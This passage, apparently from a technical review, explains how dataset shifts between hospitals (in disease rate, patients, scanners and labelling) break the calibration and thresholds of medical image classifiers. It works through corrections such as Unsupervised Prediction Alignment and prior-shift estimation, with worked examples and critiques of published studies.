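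Under manifestation shift, the disease rate can stay the same, but a given appearance becomes stronger or weaker evidence of disease. Suppose 10% of patients have a pneumothorax at both hospitals. At hospital A, most cases are large, and a faint line along the lung edge appears in 4% of patients with a pneumothorax and 2% of those without, since a skin fold can look similar. The odds of a pneumothorax given this line are $\tfrac{1}{9}\times\tfrac{4}{2}$, so the perfect model's score is 0.18. Hospital B finds more small cases, and the line appears in 20% of patients with a pneumothorax and still 2% of those without. The odds are now $\tfrac{1}{9}\times\tfrac{20}{2}$, so 53% of images with the line show a pneumothorax, but the model still gives them a score of 0.18.

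Acquisition shift has the same effect in an anticausal task. If hospital B's detector makes healthy lungs look hazier, haze is weaker evidence of disease there than at A, and scores for hazy images are too high. In a causal task, the label records what the reader sees in the image, so two identical images get the same label whichever scanners produced them. Calibration can still fail, however, because a new scanner can easily produce images unlike any in the source cohort.

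Researchers do not use these names consistently. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) lists three other names for prevalence shift: prior probability shift, label shift and class-prior change. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, use "domain shift" for any difference between hospitals, scanners, populations or protocols. General schemes also tend to leave out the anatomy, $Z$. In the classical scheme that Butler and colleagues summarise, a new scanner and a new disease stage both count as changes in $P(X\mid Y)$. Including $Z$ separates changes in the patients from changes in the equipment, which a hospital would address differently.

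Castro and colleagues define "population shift" only for causal tasks, but the term also has a looser sense. *RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023), which edits chest X-rays to test models, uses it for any difference in anatomy that does not depend on the disease in question, such as age, sex or other illnesses. It reserves "manifestation shift" for differences tied to that disease. Its examples are training data with unusually severe cases, and pneumothorax that usually appears with a chest drain because doctors insert drains to treat it. In an anticausal task, both kinds of shift change $P(Z\mid Y)$, and the "yes" in the table no longer applies. If many of hospital B's patients have old scars that resemble a tumour, a tumour-like shadow is weaker evidence of cancer there, whether or not anything about cancer itself has changed.

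### Selection bias

Two cohorts can also differ when both come from the same population, because someone chose which patients to include in the training data. Castro and colleagues describe this with a variable $S$, which is 1 if a patient enters the data and 0 if not:

$P_{\text{source}}(X,Y)=P(X,Y\mid S=1)\qquad P_{\text{target}}(X,Y)=P(X,Y)$

Dataset shift in this sense has an outside cause, such as a different scanner or city. In sample selection, a patient's image or diagnosis affects whether the patient is included in the data. The disease and the scanner work as before, but the dataset includes only some of the resulting cases.

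Collections of skin lesions with biopsy results, for example, contain few of the harmless-looking moles that make up most of a clinic's work, because doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious. If the doctor decides from the image alone, $S$ adds no information about $Y$ once $X$ is known, so $P(Y\mid X)$ is the same among biopsied and unbiopsied moles. The effect then resembles population shift. The perfect model stays calibrated for moles similar to those that doctors biopsied, but has no basis for scoring the rest.

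Doctors rarely decide which moles to biopsy from the image alone. Suppose 1,000 moles look equally unremarkable, but 50 have grown recently, and 10% of those 50 are malignant, compared with 0.5% of the other 950. About 1% of the 1,000 are then malignant. If doctors biopsy only the 50 that have grown, a model trained on the results learns that 10% of moles with this appearance are malignant, which is about ten times too high for a clinic that applies the model to every such mole. Statisticians usually reserve the term selection bias for this situation, in which selection depends on both the image and something else related to the disease. Correcting it requires knowing how the selection worked.

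Other filters have effects similar to one of the five shifts. Excluding blurred scans acts like an acquisition shift. Selecting patients by diagnosis changes the disease rate, as does training on equal numbers of diseased and healthy images. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026), a paper on detecting early cancer in the oesophagus, lists selection and the seasons as common causes of prevalence shift.

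### Cases that do not fit neatly

If hospital B's patients are older than hospital A's and therefore have more disease, the difference could be classed as a population shift or a prevalence shift. *From Adults to Children* (2026), a comparison of chest X-ray models on adults and children, notes that age can affect the appearance of the images and the distribution of findings. Butler and colleagues call the general problem confounder shift, in which a change in one background variable, here age, alters $P(X)$, $P(Y)$ and $P(Y\mid X)$ together, even though nothing has changed for patients of a given age.

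The consequences depend on whether the image reveals the patient's age. Suppose hospital A treats equal numbers of younger and older patients, and hospital B treats only older ones. At both hospitals, 5% of younger and 20% of older patients have the disease, and a certain shadow appears in 40% of diseased and 10% of healthy patients in both age groups. Among patients with the shadow, therefore, 17% of the younger and 50% of the older ones have the disease.

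If the image doesn't reveal age, the perfect model at A gives every shadow a score of 0.36, the average for A's patients. Correcting for the higher disease rate at B turns 0.36 into exactly 0.50, which matches the frequency there. If the image does reveal age, the model already gives older patients 0.50, which is right at B, and the same correction would raise it to 0.64, which is too high. X-rays usually contain some signs of age, so a real model would probably fall between these two cases. In a 2019 preprint of their paper, Castro and colleagues suggest giving the model the patient's age as an extra input when age distributions vary between sites.

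It is hard to say whether a task is causal when its labels come from radiology reports, as in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The radiologist looks at the image and writes down what it shows, which suggests the task is causal. But Castro and colleagues observe that the radiologist may also have seen blood tests, which can matter more than the image. The editing test then has no single answer, because changing the image would change some labels but not others.

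Blood tests can also create the appearance of annotation shift when both hospitals label in the same way. For example, radiologists at both hospitals might report pneumonia for 80% of patients with a faint shadow and a raised inflammation marker, and for 20% of those with the same shadow and a normal marker. If half of hospital A's patients with this shadow have a raised marker, 50% of them get a positive label. If 90% of hospital B's do, the figure is 74%. The images and the radiologists' rule are the same, but $P(Y\mid X)$ differs because the label depends on a blood test that the model never sees. Castro and colleagues accept that a case like this may have no single correct diagram and advise researchers to state which one they assume.

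The third difficult case is a portable scanner that staff use only for the sickest patients. Both of Castro and colleagues' equations assume that disease can affect the image only through the anatomy. Here disease also affects the choice of scanner, and the scanner leaves its own traces in the image. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) cites pneumonia models that relied on the markers of portable X-rays instead of the disease.

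A model that treats a portable X-ray as a sign of illness can be perfectly calibrated at hospital A, because portable X-rays there come from sicker patients. Suppose 30% of those X-rays show pneumonia, and a certain shadow is four times as common with pneumonia as without it. The correct score for a portable X-ray with this shadow is then 0.63. Hospital B uses the same portable scanner for everyone, and 8% of its patients have pneumonia, so the correct score there is 0.26. The scores differ because the hospitals have different rules for who gets a portable X-ray, even though the scanner and the appearance of pneumonia are the same.

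Butler and colleagues describe a similar problem with melanoma. Dermatologists often draw on the skin around a suspicious mole, and the ink appears in the photograph. Some mark more sparingly than others, so a model that treats ink as a sign of cancer will fail where dermatologists mark differently.

### Why unlabelled images often cannot reveal the type of shift

Most pairs of hospitals differ in several ways at once. Butler and colleagues consider such joint shifts "more common than not in healthcare". Roschewitz and colleagues list scanner, prevalence and population shifts both for the move from CheXpert to MIMIC-CXR and for the move between collections of retinal photographs (EyePACS to Messidor or Aptos). *The Mean is the Mirage* (2026) describes a pathology dataset in which centres, scanners and stains vary, and both the class proportions and the appearance of the tumours depend on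 the type of cancer.

A hospital that installs a model usually has plenty of its own images but few labels. The images can show that something has changed without showing what. Suppose 20% of hospital A's patients have a disease, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of diseased and 20% of healthy patients. In total, 32% of the X-rays at A show a shadow, and half of the patients with one have the disease. At hospital B, 50% of the X-rays show a shadow. At least three explanations fit:

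| Explanation | Disease rate | Diseased among X-rays with a shadow | Diseased among X-rays without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, for comparison | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| B has a population shift | 28% | 50% | 6% |
| B has a prevalence shift | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| B has an acquisition shift: its detector produces shadows in 42.5% of healthy patients | 20% | 32% | 8% |

A perfect model from hospital A gives each X-ray with a shadow a score of 0.50. That score is correct under one of the three explanations, far too low under another and far too high under the other. The unlabelled images are identical in all three cases, so collecting more of them would not show which explanation is right.

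*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this result. Knowing the full source distribution and the exact distribution of target images is enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible $P(Y\mid X)$ at the target. In the paper's example, the images of each class follow a bell curve, and the two curves mix in different proportions in the two cohorts. Covariate shift and label shift both fit the data but imply different error rates for every classifier, so any method that gives the right answer for one gives the wrong answer for the other.

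Unlabelled images can still rule out some explanations. Shadows appear on 80% of diseased patients' X-rays, so prevalence shift alone cannot produce a higher rate than that at hospital B. Under stronger assumptions, unlabelled images can also determine the target distribution. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) gives a set of such assumptions, including that every class still occurs at the target and that the appearance of each class changes only in restricted ways. An automatic method that identifies the type of shift from unlabelled images also needs assumptions of this kind.

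The images alone may not be enough to confirm the assumptions. *Fairness Violations and Mitigation under Covariate Shift* (2019) concludes that researchers cannot test its assumptions without labelled target data, and it calls background knowledge critical. Much of that knowledge is ordinary hospital information: which scanner and protocol staff used, which patients doctors referred, and who assigned the labels and under what rules.

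In the shadow example, a modest number of labels can show which shift occurred. Of 100 X-rays from hospital B with a shadow, about 50 would show disease under the population shift, 80 under the prevalence shift and 32 under the acquisition shift. The readers would have to follow hospital A's labelling rule, because with a more generous rule, 80 positive labels could also result from an annotation shift.

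## Differences in scanners, protocols and tissue staining

Staff often know about an acquisition shift before anyone labels an image, because they know when the hospital bought a scanner, changed a protocol or installed an update. How much these changes alter images of the same anatomy depends on the physics of the machine and the software that processes its measurements.

### How the equipment alters the image

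In radiography, X-ray photons pass through the body to a detector. If $I_0$ photons enter tissue of thickness $d$, about $I=I_0e^{-\mu d}$ get through. The attenuation coefficient $\mu$ differs between tissues and depends on photon energy, which staff control through the X-ray tube voltage. Suppose that in a low-energy beam a lump 1 cm thick has a coefficient of 0.85 per cm, and the tissue beside it 0.80. About 5% fewer photons then reach the detector behind the lump than beside it. In a higher-energy beam, the coefficients might be 0.40 and 0.38, and the difference shrinks to 2%. Lowering the dose makes the image noisier, because a count of $N$ photons varies at random by about $\sqrt{N}$. At a quarter of the dose, the noise doubles relative to the signal.

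Scanners also differ by manufacturer. Mammography machines, for example, use different metals for the X-ray tube's target and filter, which determine the photon energies. Some detectors first turn X-rays into light, which spreads a little and blurs the image, while others turn them directly into electric charge. Software then adjusts the contrast, sharpens edges and suppresses noise before the radiologist sees the image. This processing is usually proprietary, and two machines could produce different images even from identical raw measurements.

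A CT scanner measures X-ray attenuation from many angles and calculates it for each point in the body in Hounsfield units. Water is 0 on this scale and air is −1,000, so a given tissue has similar values on different scanners. Images still differ because staff choose the dose, the slice thickness and the reconstruction kernel, a filter applied during the calculation. A sharp kernel shows fine edges, such as the border of a small lung nodule, but increases noise, while a smooth kernel reduces noise and blurs those edges. Halving the dose raises the noise by about 40%, and thicker slices blend small structures with the tissue above and below them.

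MRI has no comparable scale, and the brightness of ordinary images is in arbitrary units. It depends on the sequence, the timed series of radio pulses that staff select. For a common type, the spin echo, the signal is roughly

$S\propto\rho\,(1-e^{-TR/T_1})\,e^{-TE/T_2}$

where $\rho$ is the density of hydrogen nuclei, $T_1$ and $T_2$ are time constants of the tissue, and staff set the repetition time $TR$ and the echo time $TE$. Take two tissues that differ only in $T_2$, which is 80 milliseconds in one and 100 in the other. With an echo time of 20 milliseconds, the second tissue is 5% brighter than the first. With 100 milliseconds it is 28% brighter. The strength of the magnet matters as well, because $T_1$ is longer in most tissues at 3 tesla than at 1.5, so the same settings give a different contrast.

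Retinal cameras differ in field of view, flash, sensor and colour settings. If a 45-degree camera and a 30-degree camera save images of the same width, a small haemorrhage is a third fewer pixels across in the 45-degree image. Some wide-field cameras use red and green lasers instead of white light, which changes the colour of the whole retina in the image.

In pathology, most of the colour in an image comes from laboratory staining. The standard stains, haematoxylin and eosin, turn cell nuclei blue or purple and other tissue pink. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* (Srisermphoak, Amornphimoltham and colleagues, 2026) lists staining protocols, reagent concentrations and slide scanners among the causes of colour variation. One of its datasets contains images of the same breast cancer tissue from an Aperio and a Hamamatsu scanner, which isolates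 the scanner's effect.

They trained networks on the Aperio images to sort nuclei into three grades, then tested them on Hamamatsu images. For one grade, a network trained in colour had an F1 of only 0.14. The same network trained on greyscale images reached 0.45 and did about as well as the colour version on the other two grades. Colour therefore probably explains part of the failure, but this was one of the best results from six greyscale methods tried with three networks, and the test set had only 120 images.

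A software update can alter the images from a machine that looks unchanged. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) reports that, after an upgrade to the mammography equipment, a commercial algorithm would have recalled about three times as many women for further tests. Recalibrating the threshold cut the recall rate from 47.7% to 13.0%, and each software version needed its own threshold. With these thresholds, the algorithm would have recalled 277 of the 303 women whose cancer was found at screening, and 47 of the 138 whose cancer appeared between screening rounds.

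### Comparing MRI, X-ray and CT

In *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024) used the same experimental design to compare scanner effects across MRI, X-ray and CT. They divided each of seven public datasets (four of CT scans, two of MRI scans and one of chest X-rays) by scanner manufacturer, for instance into GE and Siemens. They trained a separate network on each part, tested it on held-out patients from both parts, and repeated the experiment ten times with different random seeds.

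In Guo and colleagues' results table, AUC was lower on the other manufacturer's images in 10 of the 13 comparisons. The average fall was 0.097 for MRI, 0.067 for X-ray and 0.02 for CT. They suggest that this pattern reflects how much the settings vary and how strongly those settings affect the image. MRI has many settings that directly change the contrast between tissues. X-ray images depend on the beam's energy, dose and angle. CT scanners also differ in dose, slice thickness and pixel size, but hospitals use much more standardised settings for CT.

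The explanation fits the physics, but the experiment is weak evidence for the ranking. The MRI average depends heavily on one network, trained on prostate scans from Siemens machines, whose AUC fell from 0.791 to 0.505, about chance. Without it, the average fall for MRI is 0.034, less than for X-ray. The paper's appendix contradicts this result by describing the Siemens-trained prostate networks as the ones that transferred well. The X-ray average comes from a single Brazilian collection, where one network lost 0.018 and the other 0.116. The two manufacturers' scans also came from different patients, so patient mix could account for some of the changes.

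Random noise alone probably doesn't explain the drops in performance. Adding noise to the training images of three collections never improved performance on the other manufacturer's scans. The team measured only AUC, so the experiment doesn't show how calibration changed.

### Calibration in a study of scanned fruit

*Robustness of radiomics-based machine learning to real-world MRI distribution shifts* (2026) measured calibration using a phantom, an object that researchers scan in place of a patient. The phantom contained 16 fruits of four types, and the researchers scanned it with five MRI sequences. Software then calculated up to 107 numbers describing the shape, brightness and texture of each outlined fruit, an approach known as radiomics. A classifier made of many small decision trees used these numbers instead of features learned by a neural network.

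When training and testing used the same sequence, classifiers did about as well with only the eight features that stayed stable across sequences as with all 107. When the sequence changed, the eight stable features worked much better. They mostly describe shape and overall brightness, whereas texture features can reflect the scanner's settings. The study concludes that calibration was far more vulnerable than accuracy. When the sequence and the outline of the fruit both changed, the expected calibration error (ECE) reached 0.4. Training on altered versions of the features improved calibration more consistently than temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one number.

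*Machine Learning based Analysis for Radiomics Features Robustness in Real-World Deployment Scenarios* (2025), evidently an earlier version of the study, reached the opposite conclusion about calibration. It reported an ECE near 0.12 under every shift, although it also gave values of 0.25 to 0.30 for classifiers that used all 107 features. The 2026 version tests each classifier on a row of fruit left out of training, so no fruit appears in both the training and test data. This stricter test may explain the change.

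The result gives little indication of how large the errors would be in a hospital. Repeated scans of the same 16 fruits measure technical variation but not the variation between patients, and the worst ECE came when the outlines changed as well as the scans. The researchers call the findings hypothesis-generating.

### A mammography model on three new scanners

Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, studied scanner differences using images from real patients. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect breast cancer and chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 British cases from Hologic scanners. They then applied the model and threshold to images from three other manufacturers' scanners. The AUC was about 0.89 on all of them, so the model still ranked the images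 well.

The table gives Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, before and after a correction that the team devised:

| Scanner | Country | Cases | Index before correction | Index after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B (IMS Giotto) | Hungary | 4,152 | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| C (Siemens) | UK | 3,904 | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| D (GE) | UK | 4,115 | 0.644 | 0.640 |

On scanner B, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 65% with the original threshold, compared with 83% after the correction. On scanners C and D, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) barely changed, but sensitivity and specificity had still diverged. The index can stay stable in such cases because a gain in one offsets a loss in the other. For example, it is 0.60 when sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, and also when sensitivity is 88% and specificity is 72%. In a programme that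 screens 10,000 healthy women, the second pair means 800 more false alarms.

The team found a similar drift on the Camelyon17 lymph-node slides. Their tissue classifier kept an AUC of about 0.98 at the two hospitals outside its training data. Its index at these hospitals was 0.868 and 0.859 before correction, and 0.864 and 0.863 after. Half of the patches contain tumour, so the uncorrected figures correspond to an accuracy of about 93%. The DenseNet-121 described earlier was much less accurate at hospitals in the same collection that were outside its training data, so the size of a drop depends on the model as well as the hospital.

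### Unsupervised Prediction Alignment

The correction, called Unsupervised Prediction Alignment (UPA), adjusts the scores without labels and without retraining the network. It needs a reference set of scores, such as those from the images on which the developers chose the threshold, and an alignment set of scores from the new scanner. UPA first works out the cumulative distribution of each set, which is the share of images that score below any given value. It then finds, for every score on the new scanner, the reference score with the same share of images below it:

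$s'=F_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\bigl(F_{\text{new}}(s)\bigr)$

Here $F_{\text{new}}$ and $F_{\text{ref}}$ are the two cumulative distributions, $s$ is the original score and $s'$ the corrected one. Finally, UPA applies this conversion to each new image from that scanner. Suppose the two distributions include these points:

| Share of images below the score | Score on the new scanner | Score in the reference set |
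|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 90% | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| 98% | 0.80 | 0.60 |

A new image with a score of 0.55 gets a corrected score of 0.30, because each is the 90th percentile of its distribution. The conversion is linear between the matched points, so 0.675, halfway between 0.55 and 0.80, becomes 0.45. With a threshold of 0.30, the hospital would flag about 39% of the new scanner's images before the correction and 10% after it. The correction doesn't change the order of the images, so the AUC stays the same.

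UPA can also restore calibration to its earlier level, but it leaves the earlier errors in place. On one unseen scanner, UPA reduced the ECE from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the reference set's 0.13. But 0.13 is a large average error when only 2.5% of the reference images are positive. One likely cause is that 22.7% of the model's training images were positive, which would tend to make its scores too high for screening.

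An alignment set of only 250 cases, or 1,000 images, was enough for UPA to restore the balance between sensitivity and specificity on the mammography scanners. The team also simulated continuous use, refitting the correction every week on cases from the previous two weeks. In one simulation, they sharpened all images from scanner A after a certain date to imitate a software update. The balance changed suddenly, and UPA soon restored it. Some delay is unavoidable with this design, because the correction used in the first week after an update is fitted entirely on older images. In other simulations, a second scanner gradually replaced the first or joined it, and UPA kept the balance by fitting a separate correction for each scanner.

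### What happens if the disease rate changes

UPA assumes that the patients and the disease rate are the same as in the reference set, and that the new scanner hasn't reduced the AUC. The share of images that a model flags shows why:

$r=\pi\,\text{Se}+(1-\pi)(1-\text{Sp})$

where $\pi$ is the disease rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. UPA makes $r$ the same as in the reference set. If $\pi$ and the available combinations of sensitivity and specificity are also the same, only one combination gives that value of $r$, so both measures return to their reference levels. Strictly, this requires the whole ROC curve to be the same, since two curves with different shapes can have the same area. If $\pi$ has changed, keeping $r$ fixed leads to the wrong combination.

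Suppose 10 of every 100 X-rays in the reference set show pneumonia, and a perfect model gives only those 10 a score above the threshold of 0.5. An outbreak then raises the number to 30, while the scanner and protocol stay the same. Without UPA, the model would flag all 30. UPA lowers the scores to match the reference set, so only 10 remain above 0.5. The model then misses 20 of the 30 patients with pneumonia, and its sensitivity falls from 100% to 33%. Monitoring only the corrected scores would not reveal the outbreak.

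The effect is usually smaller in breast screening because few women have cancer. With a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, a model flags 2,120 of 10,000 women if 2% have cancer and 2,240 if 4% do. UPA would remove the extra 120 flags, mostly from healthy women.

An anonymous reviewer raised this problem in the paper's *Peer Review File*. The reviewer asked how an automated procedure could avoid correcting the wrong kind of shift, and doubted that AUC would usually stay the same when the scanner changed, because manufacturers use different beams, detectors and processing. The reviewer also pointed out that the data came from two countries. All scanner B images came from Hungary, so differences between Hungarian and British women could have contributed to the shift on the one scanner where the correction greatly improved Youden's index.

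Roschewitz and colleagues replied that AUC had in fact remained stable across all four manufacturers. They accepted that the populations might differ, but thought it mattered more that UPA had restored the balance. That result supports the correction for these datasets, though it doesn't establish that the scanner caused the whole shift. To prevent misuse, they proposed monitoring patients' age and other characteristics, and waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it so that someone could investigate. If the new disease rate is known, a hospital can resample the reference set to match it before applying UPA. If the cause of a shift is unclear, the published paper advises against automatic correction without further investigation.

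In another experiment, only the share of tumour patches varied. The more this share differed from the reference set's, the more UPA altered the scores, so a large correction can serve as a warning of a shift. But a new scanner can also cause a large correction, so someone still has to find out which change occurred.

### Later tests in screening programmes

Evidence from screening programmes has since confirmed that a threshold can fail even when the AUC stays the same. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, ran Google's mammography system at 12 London sites without influencing care. The AUC per breast was 0.98, as in earlier tests on historical data. But with thresholds set on data about eight years old, the system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other,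 compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader.

After about two weeks, the researchers raised the thresholds, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. They had aimed for rates no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. That reader's rate was now 4.7% at both services, so the second service remained far above the target. Like UPA, this adjustment relied on the share of flagged cases because the final diagnoses were not yet available. A real rise in cancer could therefore have been mistaken for excessive recalls, and cancer was more common in the second period than in the first.

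The equipment probably contributed to the shift. In the historical data, the system's recall rate was 10.9% on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% on an older one, so keeping the same manufacturer does not guarantee similar scores. Kelly and colleagues also mention changes in case mix and in the human readers' behaviour, but their study cannot separate these causes.

A device-specific threshold does not always restore performance. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) applied a commercial algorithm to 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme. On a scale from 0 to 100, the median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips, and the gap remained after they adjusted for age, breast density and other characteristics. Among cancers found by screening, the medians were 75, 74 and 28 respectively.

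With a single threshold of 23, sensitivity was about 90% on the Siemens and GE machines but 66% on the Philips machines. The best thresholds were 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. Using these reduced the overall share of flagged mammograms from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised sensitivity on the Philips machines to 77%. Radiologists had reached 94% on the same machines without the algorithm. An executive at the algorithm's maker told the researchers that most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the lower sensitivity on Philips machines. But the Philips group included only 35 cancers, so the 95% interval for the 77% figure runs from 60% to 90%. The researchers also chose the thresholds on the same mammograms they used for testing, which probably inflates all the device-specific results somewhat.

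## Differences in patients and in disease rates

UPA, the correction that aligns a new scanner's scores with an old reference set, fails when the disease rate changes because it holds the share of flagged images constant. A change in disease rate needs a different correction, which is exact if the disease rate is the only difference between two hospitals but can do harm if the patients also differ in age, other illnesses or the severity of their disease.

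### Correcting scores for a new disease rate

Bayes' rule splits the odds of disease for an image $x$ into two factors:

$\dfrac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)}=\dfrac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)}\times\dfrac{\pi}{1-\pi}$

The first factor, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more common such an image is among diseased patients than among healthy ones. The second, the prior odds, is the odds of disease in the whole cohort, where $\pi$ is the disease rate. Prevalence shift changes only the prior odds, so dividing the target cohort's equation by the source cohort's cancels the likelihood ratio. If the model is calibrated at the source, this leaves the rule given earlier, in which the odds in each score are multiplied by the target's prior odds, $\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)$, and divided by the source's, $\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)$.

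Suppose half the patients in the source cohort have the disease, but only 2% of those in the target cohort do. The prior odds fall from 1 to 1/49. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9, which become 9/49, so the corrected score is 0.155. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 10,000 target patients, 200 have the disease and 9,800 do not. If 9% of the diseased and 1% of the healthy get a score of 0.9, then 18 diseased and 98 healthy patients have that score, and 18 out of 116 is 0.155.

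| Score with a disease rate of 50% | Corrected score with a disease rate of 2% |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 0.155 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 |

The correction subtracts 3.9 from every logit, so it leaves the AUC unchanged. A hospital that wants to flag images that are more likely than not to show disease would have to use a threshold of 0.98 on the uncorrected scores instead of 0.5.

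The correction cannot make a rare disease easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence in Pulmonary Hypertension*, a review of software for detecting high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs, describes a "prevalence trap" in screening, where fewer than 1% of people have the condition. An algorithm with a specificity of 90% then produces about ten false positives for every true positive. If exactly 1% have the condition, 1,000 people include 10 with it and 990 without it, so the algorithm would flag 99 people without the condition and at most 10 with it. With corrected scores, doctors could see how unreliable these flags are, but the hospital would still have to accept more missed cases to reduce the false alarms.

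The source rate $\pi_0$ in the formula must be the disease rate that the model's scores reflect, which may differ from the share of diseased images in the training data. If a developer gives positive images eight times the usual weight, as Chapagai and colleagues did for pneumothorax, the model's predicted odds will be about eight times too high. Using the true source rate in the formula would leave that error in place.

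### Estimating the disease rate without labels

A hospital that doesn't know its disease rate from past diagnoses can estimate it from the model's scores on unlabelled images. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) does this with expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for estimating unobserved quantities. The procedure starts with the source rate as its guess for the target rate and corrects every target score as if that guess were right. The average of the corrected scores becomes the next guess, and the two steps repeat until the guess stops changing.

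For example, a model might give only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and be calibrated at a source with a disease rate of 50%. It gives a score of 0.9 to 90% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones. At a hospital where 2% of patients have the disease, 11.6% of images get a score of 0.9. The average score is 0.116 × 0.9 + 0.884 × 0.1, so the first estimate of the disease rate is 19%. Correcting the scores for a rate of 19% and averaging again gives 10%, the next round gives 7%, and the estimates eventually settle at 2%.

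The other common method needs only the share of images that the model flags. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, call it black-box shift estimation, although they acknowledge that epidemiologists had used the same estimator decades earlier. For a yes/no finding it rearranges the equation for the share of flagged images, $r$:

$\pi_1=\dfrac{r-(1-\text{Sp})}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}$

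The sensitivity (Se) and specificity (Sp) come from labelled source images. In the example both are 0.9, so the estimate is (0.116 − 0.1)/0.8, or 2% again. Black-box estimation attributes the whole change in $r$ to the disease rate, whereas UPA starts from the same equation but assumes that the disease rate has stayed the same and that the change comes from the scanner. The flags alone cannot show which assumption is correct.

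Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true rate as the samples grow, even if the model is biased or uncalibrated. The proof requires that every disease class at the target also occur in the source data, and that the model flag diseased and healthy patients at different rates. A weak classifier makes the estimate less precise, because the formula divides any error in $r$ by Se + Sp − 1. With 1,000 images in the example, the standard error of the estimated disease rate is about 1.3 percentage points, which is large compared with a true rate of 2%. If sensitivity and specificity were only 0.7, it would be about 3.7 points. A margin of error of half a point would take roughly 25,000 images even with the better classifier. In small samples the estimate can also be negative, and the method then sets it to zero.

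Saerens and colleagues compared the two approaches on artificial data with 20 numerical features. They trained small neural networks on 500 cases of each class, then applied them to test sets of 1,000 cases with different class proportions. When the true rate was 10%, EM estimated 14.7% on average and the method based on flags estimated 18.1%. When it was 90%, the estimates were 85.6% and 80.9%. Both methods erred towards the training rate of 50%. The second method's error was larger, probably partly because the networks' error rates were measured on the training data, where networks usually do better than on new cases. Correcting the outputs with EM still improved accuracy. At a true rate of 10%, it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, and using the true rate would have raised it to 94.0%.

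EM depends more on calibration than the other method because it averages the scores themselves. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, therefore calibrate the model on held-out source images first. They found that temperature scaling often left the average score for a class above or below its true share. Temperature scaling only divides the logits, so it cannot correct a score of 0.5, where the logit is zero. Adding a constant for each class removes most of the bias. For a yes/no finding, this is equivalent to Platt scaling, which fits a slope and an intercept on the logit scale.

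Alexandari and colleagues also take $\pi_0$ from the average score on the held-out source images instead of the share of positive labels. If the two differ, using the share of labels would make EM estimate a change in the disease rate even when the target cohort is identical to the source cohort. With these precautions, EM generally did better than black-box estimation and a refined version of it on sets of small images and on retinal photographs with diabetic damage. Alexandari and colleagues also prove that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so it cannot get stuck at a local maximum that is not the global one, a possibility that Saerens and colleagues had left open.

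Both methods require that diseased images look the same in both places, and that healthy images do too. This assumption is easiest to defend when developers have changed the disease rate themselves, for example by training on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients chosen only by diagnosis. It is also plausible in an outbreak, the example that both Lipton and colleagues and Alexandari and colleagues use. It is much less plausible when the rate differs because one hospital receives referrals from others, since doctors tend to refer the more serious cases. A new scanner also breaks the assumption.

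### Tests on 30 medical imaging tasks

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) measured the effects of ignoring a change in disease rates. The team trained classifiers for 30 medical imaging tasks and simulated new hospitals by drawing subsets of the test images with different class proportions. Only the disease rate changes in this setup, so it isolates prevalence shift better than a comparison of two real hospitals could.

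Ignoring the shift in disease rate affected calibration, the choice of threshold and the assessment of performance. It affected the assessment because some performance measures, such as accuracy, depend on the disease rate. For instance, a model with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% has an accuracy of 87.5% if half the patients are diseased but 80.3% if 2% are, even though its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both cases.

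Temperature scaling was not enough to restore calibration. Multiplying the logits by a factor and adding a constant for each class worked better. The factor and constants were fitted on labelled source images weighted to match the class proportions at the new hospital, so the method needs that hospital's disease rate but no labels from it.

The 2023 work does not tell a hospital how to find its own disease rate. A later journal article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), concludes that the rate can be estimated accurately and reliably from data across the same number of tasks, and it adds this estimate to the workflow. Its experiments suggest that this could lead to better decisions and more reliable performance estimates than current practice. Together, the two publications make a good case for correcting for a change in disease rate when nothing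 else has changed. But drawing subsets from one collection guarantees that diseased images look the same before and after the shift, and that assumption is the most likely to fail between real hospitals. Gains measured this way therefore show what the correction can achieve under favourable conditions.

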